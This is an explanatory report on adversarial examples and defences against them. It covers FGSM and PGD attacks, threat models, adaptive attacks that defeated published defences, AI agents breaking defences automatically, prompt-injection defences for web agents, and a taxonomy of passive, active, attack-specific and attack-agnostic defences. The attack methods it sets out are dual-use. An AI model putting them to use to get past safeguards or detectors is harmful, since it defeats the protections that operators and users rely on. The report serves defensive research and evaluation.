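# Passive and Active, Attack-Specific and Attack-Agnostic Defences Against Adversarial Examples

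## What is an adversarial example, and how is a defence tested?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. It may be a photograph with noise too faint for a person to notice, or a spam email reworded to slip past a filter. With chatbots, it is often a prompt written to draw out text the developer wants the model to withhold.

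Researchers have proposed many defences. Some harden the model, while others try to detect an attack in progress and respond to it. Some also need samples of the attack they are meant to stop. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers had quickly shown most of the defences published by then to be ineffective. They attributed much of this to how the inventors had tested their defences.

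Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. By 2004, researchers were already fooling the simple classifiers in spam filters, according to a guide to attacks on AI by the US standards institute NIST (2025). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that they looked unchanged, but a leading image network of the time labelled the altered ones "ostrich".

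Real attackers tend to use cruder methods than faint noise. NIST describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Most research focuses on faint noise mainly because it is easy to define and measure.

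### How small is a small change?

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For a colour image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length that the attacker adds to x, giving x′ = x + δ. If δ is small and f now returns the wrong label, x′ is an adversarial example. The symbol ε (epsilon) denotes the limit on the size of δ.

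Size needs a yardstick, and two are common. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

Under an L∞ limit the attacker may touch every pixel, but may move none of them by more than ε. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, which adds up all the changes:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

CIFAR-10 is a standard test set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually set the L∞ limit at 8/255, meaning eight of the 255 brightness steps, and the L2 limit at 0.5. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 limit. Changing one number by 0.4 stays within the L2 limit but is about thirteen times the L∞ limit. A model that resists every change within one limit may therefore still be fooled by a change that only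 the other allows. The set of changes that a test allows is its perturbation type. Rotating an image and putting a sticker on it are other perturbation types.

Outside images, the size of a change can be hard to define. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) considers a malware detector that examines the system functions a program calls. If an attacker replaces a call that writes a file, nobody can say whether a call that reads a file is a smaller change than one that writes to the system registry. The attacker is constrained instead by the need for the altered program to still carry out its malicious function.

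Carlini and colleagues concede that distance limits are a poor match for real threats, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems fair, as long as a good score at a limit of 8/255 isn't taken as evidence that the model resists adversarial stickers.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 1,000 input features by a weight and adding the results. Every weight has size 0.1, some positive and some negative. An attacker raises each feature by 0.01 if its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 if its weight is negative. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001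 to the score, so together they add 1.0. If the model labels any input with a score above zero "safe", an input that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5 and is labelled safe, although no feature has visibly changed. With 10,000 features, the same change to each would shift the score by 10.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect here because its increases and decreases mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.03. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast in a real network that classified handwritten digits. The network still got about half the digits right under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none right under adversarial noise roughly a sixteenth as strong.

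Deep networks are not simple sums, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed that they behave enough like sums for the same argument to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the networks were more non-linear along the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic explains how many small nudges can add up to a big one, but it probably doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

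### How an attack finds the change

Training a network means adjusting its weights θ to lower the loss L, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong. A gradient attack uses the same method to raise the loss for the true label y, but it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input x. The gradient ∇ₓL indicates which way to change each pixel, because it gives the slope of the loss as that pixel brightens.

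The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of the full permitted size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is the worst possible change when the score is linear. For a deep network it is an estimate based on the slope at the starting point, though often a good one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that, with a large ε of 0.3, it cut an ordinary digit-reading network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

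Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures the slope afresh at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back within the ε limit if a step overshoots it. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of two brightness levels within a limit of eight. They also ran PGD on a handful of images from 100,000 random starting points each. The final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They did not rule out rare points with much higher loss that PGD misses.

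### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A defence needs a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Without one, nobody can refute the claim that the defence works. The goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer; a malware author, for example, wants only to turn "malicious" into "harmless". Capability covers the type of perturbation and its size limit ε, and often how many times the attacker may query the model.

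Most of the vocabulary describes how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which may be confidence scores or just the final label. Even with this limited access, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

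An attacker can also work without querying the target model. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another, so the attacker can build a substitute model, attack it, and send the results to the target. Transfer is unreliable, however. When Szegedy and colleagues passed examples between small digit-reading models, the second model's error rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair.

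The results of Mądry and colleagues for a single CIFAR-10 model show how much the choice of attack matters. The researchers had hardened the model by adversarial training, which means training it on attacks generated against it as it learns.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | White-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | White-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | White-box | 45.8% |
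| PGD, 7 steps | Transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Transferred from an unhardened version | 86.0% |

A tester who had tried only the last attack would have announced a nearly perfect defence.

For this reason, researchers normally assume a white-box attacker, even when a real one would know less. Security engineers have likewise assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the design, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep a small secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace this secret and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

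### Three numbers to ask for

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst attack that the threat model permits. Testers usually can't compute that worst case, so they report accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. In the table above, clean accuracy is 87.3% and measured robust accuracy is 45.8%. The measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, and existing proofs cover only the particular inputs that someone has checked.

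Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a good deal since 2017, but at the expense of accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 limit has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, and 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks. The best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so it mislabels 5 of every 1,000 clean images, while the hardened model mislabels 64. Hardening does not explain the whole difference, since the ordinary models often have better architectures. Across all the hardened models in this category, the average gap in clean accuracy is 12.0 points against the best ordinary model and 7.6 points against ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. Where attacks are rare, even the smaller gap may do more harm than the attacks would.

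The third number, the false positive rate, applies to detectors, which flag suspicious inputs. It is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags as attacks. At a rate of 5%, a service that receives a million harmless inputs a day would flag 50,000 of them. Making the detector less sensitive lowers the rate but lets more attacks through. An attack on such a system succeeds only if the altered input fools the classifier and avoids being flagged, so the system's robust accuracy means little without its false positive rate.

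### Why the test has to be adaptive

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. An off-the-shelf attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so a defence that flattens or scrambles the gradient will stall PGD without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. One published defence masked gradients deliberately, keeping only the largest values in each layer so that the network's output jumped unpredictably. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether an attack that ignores gradients does better than a white-box attack that uses them. If it does, the defence is probably masking gradients.

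*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how the field slowly learned this. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten published detection methods. In 2018 they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obscured gradients, and the three researchers circumvented all seven. Reviewers and authors learned from these results, and by 2020 the inventors of nearly every new defence ran an adaptive test on it.

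In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether those tests were any good. They chose thirteen defences from the top conferences to cover different ideas, and circumvented every one. Most proved no more robust than an undefended model. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences replied and confirmed the results.

One defence blanked out random pixels and reconstructed the image before classifying it. Its inventors had evaluated it fairly thoroughly, including with adaptive attacks, but a better attack cut its accuracy from 35% to 15%. A version combined with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, while adversarial training alone gave the same architecture more than 40%, so the extra defence had made the model weaker. Tramèr and colleagues had expected a second defence, which used detectors, to withstand attack because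 its inventors "seemed to have done everything right". At a false positive rate of 5%, its robust accuracy dropped from 30% to 11%. The inventors had tested it with an attack whose objective differed slightly from what an attacker needs. A third defence's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10, and its detector flagged none of the attacks.

None of this required new technology. The defences' inventors had often tested them with an adaptive attack that had worked on an earlier defence, without rethinking it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that blocks it. Surviving even a long list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A single successful attack refutes a defence, but a failed one may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough.

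An adaptive attack does not have to be white-box, although NIST classifies adaptive attacks as white-box. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which concerns AI agents that browse the web, assumes an attacker who knows a defence's prompts and decision rules but has no access to its weights, and who gets up to ten rounds of queries. That attacker is probably the realistic one for a company that runs its model behind a web service. As with earlier defences, stronger adaptive attacks got past existing defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

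AI agents can now break some defences without human help. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of real defences, and the best agent succeeded against 21% of them. Tramèr and colleagues had argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because a person must study each defence and tailor the attack to it. The agents tested used models from early 2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since, so a developer choosing a defence today should not count on attackers lacking the expertise to adapt.

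## What do the four terms mean, and do the two distinctions line up?

Passive and active defence are military terms. US doctrine on air and missile threats defines active defence as direct action to destroy an incoming threat or reduce its effect, as when a Patriot battery shoots down a missile. Passive defence is every other measure that limits what an attack can achieve, such as camouflage, dispersal and reinforced buildings. *Active Cyber Defense* (Denning and Strawser, 2017) adapted both definitions to computer security by replacing "air and missile" with "cyber".

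Denning and Strawser summarise active defences as direct actions against specific threats, and passive defences as protection against a variety of possible threats. Encryption is passive because it makes a stolen message unreadable but does nothing to stop the theft. Antivirus software that recognises and blocks a malicious program is active, as is a honeypot, a decoy system that lures attackers to a place where the defender can watch them. Part of Denning and Strawser's aim was to argue that "active defence" covers much more than hacking back at the attacker's own computers, which is what many people in security take the term to mean. They also argue that most active defence is harmless to outsiders.

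### When does a defence become active?

Small changes can move a defence from one category to the other. A login page that only rejects wrong passwords is passive in this scheme, because the attacker can keep guessing. If the page also locks the account after three wrong guesses, it has an active element, because it has acted against this particular attacker, who must now try another account or another way in. Similarly, a firewall rule that blocks all traffic to an unused port is passive, since it only closes a gap, but the same rule is part of an active defence if a security system wrote it in response to hostile traffic.

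Detection without a response is hard to classify as passive or active. An intrusion detection system raises an alarm when it sees suspicious traffic, and an intrusion prevention system also blocks the traffic. Denning and Strawser call detection alone "more passive", which fits the military definition, where detection and warning are listed as passive measures. But an alarm that a guard answers within a minute does much the same job as an automatic block, though it does nothing if nobody answers. New America's *The Sliding Scale of Cyber Security* (2015) places passive and active defence next to each other on a continuum of five categories, from system architecture to offence.

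*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) sorts defences into "complete defence", where the model still labels an adversarial example correctly, and "detection only", where the method flags the input so that the system can reject it. Flagging and rejecting are separate steps, and most of the research effort has gone into flagging.

### What does a defence need to know about the attack?

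The other distinction comes from machine learning. Rosenberg and colleagues survey attacks on security products such as malware detectors, and sort defences in two ways. They first separate detection methods, which look for adversarial examples, from robustness methods, which make the classifier harder to fool without looking for them. They then call a defence attack-specific if it requires adversarial examples generated by the attack, and attack-agnostic if it does not.

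Adversarial training is attack-specific by this definition because it requires choosing an attack and running it to produce training examples. Distillation is attack-agnostic because it uses no attack. It trains a second network to imitate the first network's confidence scores, in the hope that the second will be less sensitive to small changes in the input.

However, the definition also says that an attack-agnostic defence works against all types of attack, and later in the survey Rosenberg and colleagues define the term by that property alone. Anyone can check whether a defence was built without examples by reading its code, but working against every attack is a much more ambitious property that has to be shown by testing.

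A defence can be built without assumptions about the attack and still fail against a strong one. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) set out to build such a defence, using no attack examples. Their system alters each input in many ways, for instance by rotating, shifting or denoising it. A separate classifier labels each altered version, and the system combines their answers, for instance by a vote. They attacked a version with 22 classifiers on CIFAR-100, a test set like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred categories, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the system. When the attacker could change an image by at most 5% of its size, measured by L2 distance, only 7.4% of the attacked images fooled the vote. When the limit was 27.5%, 71.8% did, though those changes were heavy enough for a person to notice and each image took about 34 seconds to make.

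The survey's view that attack-agnostic defences are "more generic and are therefore preferable" holds if the two kinds of defence protect equally well, but often they don't. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, graded the strength of 45 defences on a three-step scale. Five of the six defences with the top grade were certified defences, which prove mathematically that no adversarial example exists within a set limit and so need no attack examples. The sixth was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which is attack-specific. All twelve detectors in the catalogue got the lowest grade, whether or not they had learned from attacks. The grades are the judgement of three researchers in 2020, and the field has since advanced, but they don't support the idea that a defence is stronger because it is attack-agnostic.

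### Agnostic to what?

An attack consists of a perturbation type and an algorithm for finding a perturbation of that type. Serban and colleagues classify attacks separately by perturbation type (whether the attacker adds noise or transforms the image geometrically) and by the kind of algorithm used. A defence can be agnostic to the algorithm and still depend entirely on the perturbation type.

Some defences come with a proof that a given photograph keeps its label under any change of at most 8/255 per pixel. The proof covers FGSM, PGD and any other algorithm, present or future, whose result stays within that limit. Such a defence can accurately be called attack-agnostic, although it offers no protection against rotations or stickers.

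*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) concludes that large and small changes to an input matter equally for security. Its example is a spam filter. Early research on fooling such filters let the attacker alter every character of an email, while the later literature on adversarial examples would allow perhaps a few. The smaller change looks more alarming to a person because it is harder to see, but this makes no difference to the filter. A spammer has no reason to stop at a few characters, so a filter that resists only small edits may give little protection.

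Confusing the two senses has also made the debate about adversarial training less clear. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, says that training on one attack algorithm does not make a model resist a different one, but a few lines later it reports that adversarial training with PGD resisted various types of attack and was the most promising defence at the time. These statements can both be right. If PGD is about as strong as gradient attacks get, as Mądry and colleagues conjectured, a model that withstands it should also withstand weaker algorithms within the same perturbation limit, but this reasoning does not extend to other perturbation types.

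The similar term "model-agnostic" describes a defence that can protect many kinds of classifier. Meng and colleagues wanted their system to have this property as well, and ran it with both deep networks and linear support vector machines, a much simpler and older kind of classifier. A defence can be model-agnostic without being attack-agnostic, or the reverse. A filter that has learned to recognise the output of a single attack is attack-specific, but it is model-agnostic if it can sit in front of any classifier. A proof technique that handles only one network design needs no attack examples but is not model-agnostic.

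### The same words with opposite meanings

Some machine-learning papers use "passive" and "active" in almost the reverse of their security senses. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *An Overview of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, call a defence active if it improves the robustness of the network, and give distillation and adversarial training as examples. Their passive defences are detection and the cleaning of inputs before classification.

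*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on AI systems that review scientific papers, also contrasts "proactive" with passive defences. It compares the proactive kind to preventive medicine and the passive kind to a security check at the door. Its passive defences include detectors that intercept attacks in real time, although interception is among the clearest cases of active defence that Denning and Strawser offer.

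*Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2019) also calls detectors passive, but for a different reason. A method that only flags suspicious inputs leaves the model unable to keep working during an attack. That is a serious fault in a self-driving car, which still has to decide what to do after it rejects a camera image. "Passive" here means roughly "unable to keep the service running", which has little to do with air defence.

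Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, stay close to the security usage. They call defences active if they control the system's responses during an attack, for example by rejecting a query or returning a misleading answer. They contrast these with model hardening and argue that a system facing black-box attackers needs both. Such an attacker learns a little from every reply, so changing the replies acts directly against the attack. A hardened model cannot do this because it does not change in response to queries.

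The disagreement seems to come from two ideas of what makes a defence active. Chen and colleagues call a defence active if it improves the model before any attack arrives, and they treat a filter as passive because it acts only once an attack arrives. In the security sense, a defence is active if it acts on the attacker, so an improved model counts as passive. Both are reasonable uses of English, but readers can go wrong when they carry a finding from one paper to another. A reader who learns from Tsingenopoulos and colleagues that active defences are a necessary complement to hardening, and then looks up active defences in Chen and colleagues, will find a list of ways to harden a model.

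Research on model theft, where an attacker tries to copy a model by sending it many queries and training on the replies, classifies defences in yet another way. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) calls defences active if they alter the model's outputs to spoil the copy, passive if they shorten the outputs or try to detect the attack, and "reactive" if they try to prove afterwards that a theft took place. It puts its own defence in a fourth category, "pro-active".

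Proactive and reactive are no safer as replacements, because they have two established meanings. Serban and colleagues use them for timing in the arms race. A reactive defender improves the system after someone discovers a new attack, while a proactive one tries to anticipate attacks. They add that most research on adversarial examples is arguably reactive, since it deals with small perturbations that are already well known. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* uses proactive for defences that make the model more robust and reactive for those that detect adversarial images before they reach the model. Adversarial training against faint noise is therefore reactive in one survey and proactive in another from the same year.

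### Where the two distinctions cross

In this report, a passive defence makes the model or its fixed processing harder to fool and treats every input alike, without judging whether an attack is under way. An active defence judges whether an input is an attack or a user is an attacker, and acts on that judgement, for example by refusing the input or by misleading or banning the user. These definitions follow the security usage. This report also counts a detector as active, on the assumption that something acts on its flags, usually by rejecting the input. A detector that only writes to a log is a warning system until someone reads the log and acts on it.

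A defence is attack-specific if it needs examples of an attack to work against that attack, and attack-agnostic if its developer built it without any attack examples. An attack-agnostic defence may still assume a type of perturbation, and the label does not indicate how well the defence performs.

| | Attack-specific | Attack-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | *Adversarial training:* the model learns from attacks made against it. | *Randomised smoothing:* the model labels many noisy copies of the input, and the most common label wins. *Colour-depth reduction:* every image loses its finest shades before the model sees it. |
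| **Active** | *Trained detector:* a second classifier learns to tell adversarial examples from normal inputs, and the system rejects what it flags. | *Reconstruction detector:* a network that has learned to rebuild normal data flags inputs it rebuilds badly. *Stateful detection:* the service compares each query with earlier ones and acts on suspicious series. |

Denning and Strawser's summary might suggest that only two of these four cells are filled. If active defences deal with specific threats and passive ones with a variety, then active defences should be attack-specific and passive ones attack-agnostic. Some classic security tools fit that pattern. Antivirus software is active, and its vendors must release a new signature, a pattern that identifies a program, whenever a new strain of malware appears. Encryption is passive and does not depend on who is listening or how.

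In machine learning, the pattern fails in its most important case, adversarial training. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call this the most reliable mitigation to date, and researchers have tested it harder than any other defence against adversarial examples. It is passive because the finished model handles every input in the same way and never checks for an attack. It is also attack-specific because the model is trained against an attack that its developer chose.

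The opposite cell of the table also has an example. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a system that monitors sensor data from industrial plants using autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. The system needed no examples of attacks, yet to avoid detection, attackers had to give up much of the damage they could have done. The same survey covers the other two cells with a detector for forged biometric data that relies on adversarial examples and a method of denoising iris scans that needs none. The survey therefore has examples in all four cells, although its definitions don't specify whether the two distinctions are independent.

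The two distinctions do not line up because "specific" means different things in each. For Denning and Strawser, a specific threat is an attack that somebody is carrying out now. For Rosenberg and colleagues, a specific attack is a kind of attack of which the defender already has samples. A defence can respond to an attack in progress without having samples of that kind of attack. Denning and Strawser describe, for example, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that continuously checks a user's identity from habits such as typing rhythm and mouse movements, and could cut off access when the behaviour stops matching. The system would act against a particular intruder, so it is active. It needs to learn only from the rightful owner's behaviour, so in Rosenberg and colleagues' terms it is attack-agnostic.

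Passive and active describe what happens when an input arrives, while attack-specific and attack-agnostic describe what the developer needed beforehand. An active defence needs a low false positive rate for as long as it runs. An attack-specific defence has to be updated for new attacks. A trained detector has to meet both requirements, and Serban and colleagues point out that detectors may need retraining because different attacks can leave different perturbations.

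### Defences that are hard to place

Input purification tries to remove the perturbation before the model sees the input, for example by smoothing an image or rebuilding it with a second network. Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues and Serban and colleagues, group it with detection because both happen in front of the model. Serban and colleagues call both kinds "guards". Rosenberg and colleagues instead count denoising as a robustness method. In the usage adopted above, a defence is active if the system makes a judgement about the input. Purification is therefore passive if every input goes through the same cleaning, however elaborate, and active if a detector picks out suspicious inputs and the system cleans only those. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* mentions such an arrangement, in which detected images go to a recovery procedure instead of being discarded.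 Purification can also be either attack-agnostic, if the cleaner was trained only on normal images, or attack-specific, if it was trained to undo a particular attack.

Certified models that abstain are harder to classify as passive or active. Randomised smoothing, as Meng and colleagues describe it, discards predictions in which the leading label is not significantly ahead of the rest, so an input can end up with no label. From outside, this looks the same as a detector rejecting an attack, but the test only checks whether the votes are clear, and a harmless but blurred photograph may also fail it. The defence is passive because abstention reflects the model's uncertainty, not a judgement about the sender. If the operator treats each abstention as an alarm and suspends users who cause too many, the whole system becomes active. Under either label, a comparison with a detector should count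 the harmless inputs on which the model abstains alongside the detector's false positives, since the user gets no answer in either case.

A detector may also use attack examples only to set its threshold. Wei and colleagues tested a method that compares the model's prediction for an image with its prediction for a denoised copy, and flags the image if the two differ by more than a threshold. The comparison needs no attack examples, but one version used adversarial examples to set the threshold. That version flagged 80.6% of adversarial inputs on average across ten attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Thresholds set without attack examples also caught a reasonable share, but they flagged more harmless images. The tuned version is attack-specific because it needs attack examples to reach its advertised performance, although it would look attack-agnostic from a description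 of its mechanism. The experiment used adversarial examples generated in advance, not adaptive attacks, so neither result is much evidence of how the method would perform against a capable opponent.

Combined defences don't fit into one cell. The system that Wei and colleagues proposed tries to repair each adversarial input so that the model labels it correctly, and flags the inputs it cannot repair. They add the shares of repaired and flagged inputs into a single "defence success rate", which was 83.5% for one version of the system over the same ten attacks. That total may be the right figure for a photo-sharing site. The self-driving car they mention, however, cannot use a flagged image, so its designer would want the share of repaired inputs on its own.

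## How does training on attacks harden a model, and does it help against other attacks?

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low on average over the training images. For adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues set a harder goal:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as every change of at most 8/255 per pixel, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner max is the loss when the attacker picks the most damaging change δ for each image, and the outer min means that the developer picks weights to keep that worst loss low on average. If the worst loss on an image is low enough, no change in S can fool the model on that image, whichever algorithm the attacker uses.

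The formula specifies a perturbation type and a size limit, but not an attack algorithm. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the developer approximates it by running an attack, usually PGD, which makes the defence attack-specific.

### One step of training

Training goes through the images in batches. For their CIFAR-10 model, Mądry and colleagues did the following with each batch:

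1. Move every image to a random point within the limit of 8/255.
2. Take seven PGD steps of 2/255 each to raise the loss, leaving the weights alone.
3. Run the model on the altered images and compare its answers with the original, correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights once to lower the loss on those altered images.

The weights are now slightly different, so the next batch needs a fresh attack.

Changing the weights in the fourth step also changes which δ is worst, so it isn't obvious that the step makes progress. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, implies that the slope at the worst δ is still a good direction to follow. Its conditions don't strictly hold for neural networks, and PGD only finds an approximate worst case, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

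The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small digit-reading networks against PGD, they ended up with networks that gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made the networks accurate. A simple boundary can be enough to separate two groups of images, but the boundary has to bend much more to also stay clear of a small box around every image.

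### What it costs

Ordinary training needs one forward pass per batch to compute the answers and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Each PGD step needs its own pair, so ten steps plus the weight update take about eleven times as many passes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the real multiplier at nine, probably because an attack step can skip computing gradients for the weights.

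Training on a one-step attack would reduce the work to two pairs of forward and backward passes per update, but it is unstable. Partway through training, a model can suddenly lose its resistance to many-step attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the strongest known fast method collapsed in half its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and the models averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Only a many-step method did better in that comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

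Longer training can also reduce robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose robust accuracy on test images jumped when the developer first reduced the size of the weight adjustments, then fell significantly as training continued. Developers usually guard against this by testing saved versions during training and keeping the most robust one.

### Against a stronger algorithm or a larger change

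A defence trained on one attack might stop only that attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large-ε examples from FGSM, a one-step method, the networks showed no robustness against PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow set of changes that a network can learn to handle only those. With a small ε the problem mostly goes away, because one step then lands close to where PGD would.

PGD training has held up much better. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened image models, tests them with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients. It lists the Mądry model's accuracy under attack as 44.04%. Mądry and his colleagues measured 45.8% with 20-step PGD in 2017, so newer attacks have lowered the figure by less than two points, which is true of very few other defences from that period.

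The hardened models of Mądry and colleagues did as well or better when ε was below its training value, but the digit model's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed its training value of 0.3. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found a likely reason in the first layer of such a network. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are pure black, and the layer had learned to filter out any brightness below about ε. This blocks noise within the limit but lets slightly stronger noise through.

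The same filter had made the model look more robust than it was. Mądry and colleagues reported that their digit model, trained only on L∞ noise, also kept fairly good accuracy under L2 changes as large as 4.5. An L2 attacker can spend the whole budget on pushing a few pixels past the threshold, but PGD doesn't find these changes because the loss is flat until a pixel crosses the threshold, a problem known as gradient masking. When Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that need no gradients on their own L∞-trained digit model, its accuracy was 11.3% at an L2 limit of only 2.

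Developers can train with a larger ε, but this tends to lower accuracy on clean images. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained the same network on ImageNet-100, a hundred-category subset of ImageNet, with L∞ limits from 1/255 to 32/255. Clean accuracy fell from 86.2% at the smallest limit to 70.8% at the largest.

### Why protection against one type may exclude another

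Tramèr and Boneh proved that in one simple problem no model can resist two particular types of change at once. They took the problem from earlier work by Dimitris Tsipras and others.

Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted only 0.02 towards the label. A model that sums the weak features is right 97.7% of the time, because these small shifts add up.

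An L∞ attacker who moves every feature by 0.04 reverses all the leanings, and the model that adds them up is then right only 2.3% of the time. A model that uses only the strong feature stays 90% accurate. An L1 attacker has a budget that limits the sum of all the changes. With a budget of 2, this attacker can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, which completely defeats the model that relies on it. The same budget is far too small to matter to the model that adds up the leanings, because its total is typically around 200 on the correct side.

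The theorem shows that, for any model on this problem, the error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same result when the two attacks are L∞ noise and small rotations or shifts, because an attacker who moves the image can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. They add that the problem is much simpler than real data, so it shows how a conflict can arise but not that real images contain one.

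### Training on several types at once

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 found a milder conflict. They trained one model on L∞ noise of up to 4/255, half the usual limit, and another on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. The first had 71.0% accuracy under L∞ noise, but this fell to 8.7% when the attacker could choose noise or rotation for each image. The second resisted about 83% of rotation attacks but no noise attacks.

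They then trained a model on both attacks, running both on each image and using whichever raised the loss more. This model scored 65.7% against an attacker who could choose either attack, up from 8.7%. If the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict, a single model could have reached 71.0%. For L∞ and L1 noise, the corresponding scores were 61.1% and 66.2%.

I would call that tolerable, except that the protection covers only the listed types, each used alone. An attacker who combined a weaker rotation with weaker noise cut the 65.7% to 56.0%. Even on handwritten digits, a model trained jointly on three kinds of noise got only about 50% right, partly because it had again learned to mask its gradients.

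Computation grows with the number of attack types, because each type needs its own attack on every batch. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes newer methods that try to avoid this by picking one attack type at random for each training step, or by more often picking the types the model currently handles worst. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which takes less computation than training on all the types from scratch.

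### Attacks that nobody trained on

Developers rarely know every attack in advance. Kang and colleagues built a benchmark for this situation, with attacks that simulate fog and snow, alter an image inside its JPEG compression, or overlay wavy patterns. They trained 48 models and scored each against attacks it had not seen. A score of 100 means the model does as well as one trained specifically against that attack.

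Stronger L∞ training helped at first and then hurt. As the training limit rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score against six unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5, and it fell further to 31.8 at 32/255. Tests using only L∞ attacks would have shown improvement over most of that range.

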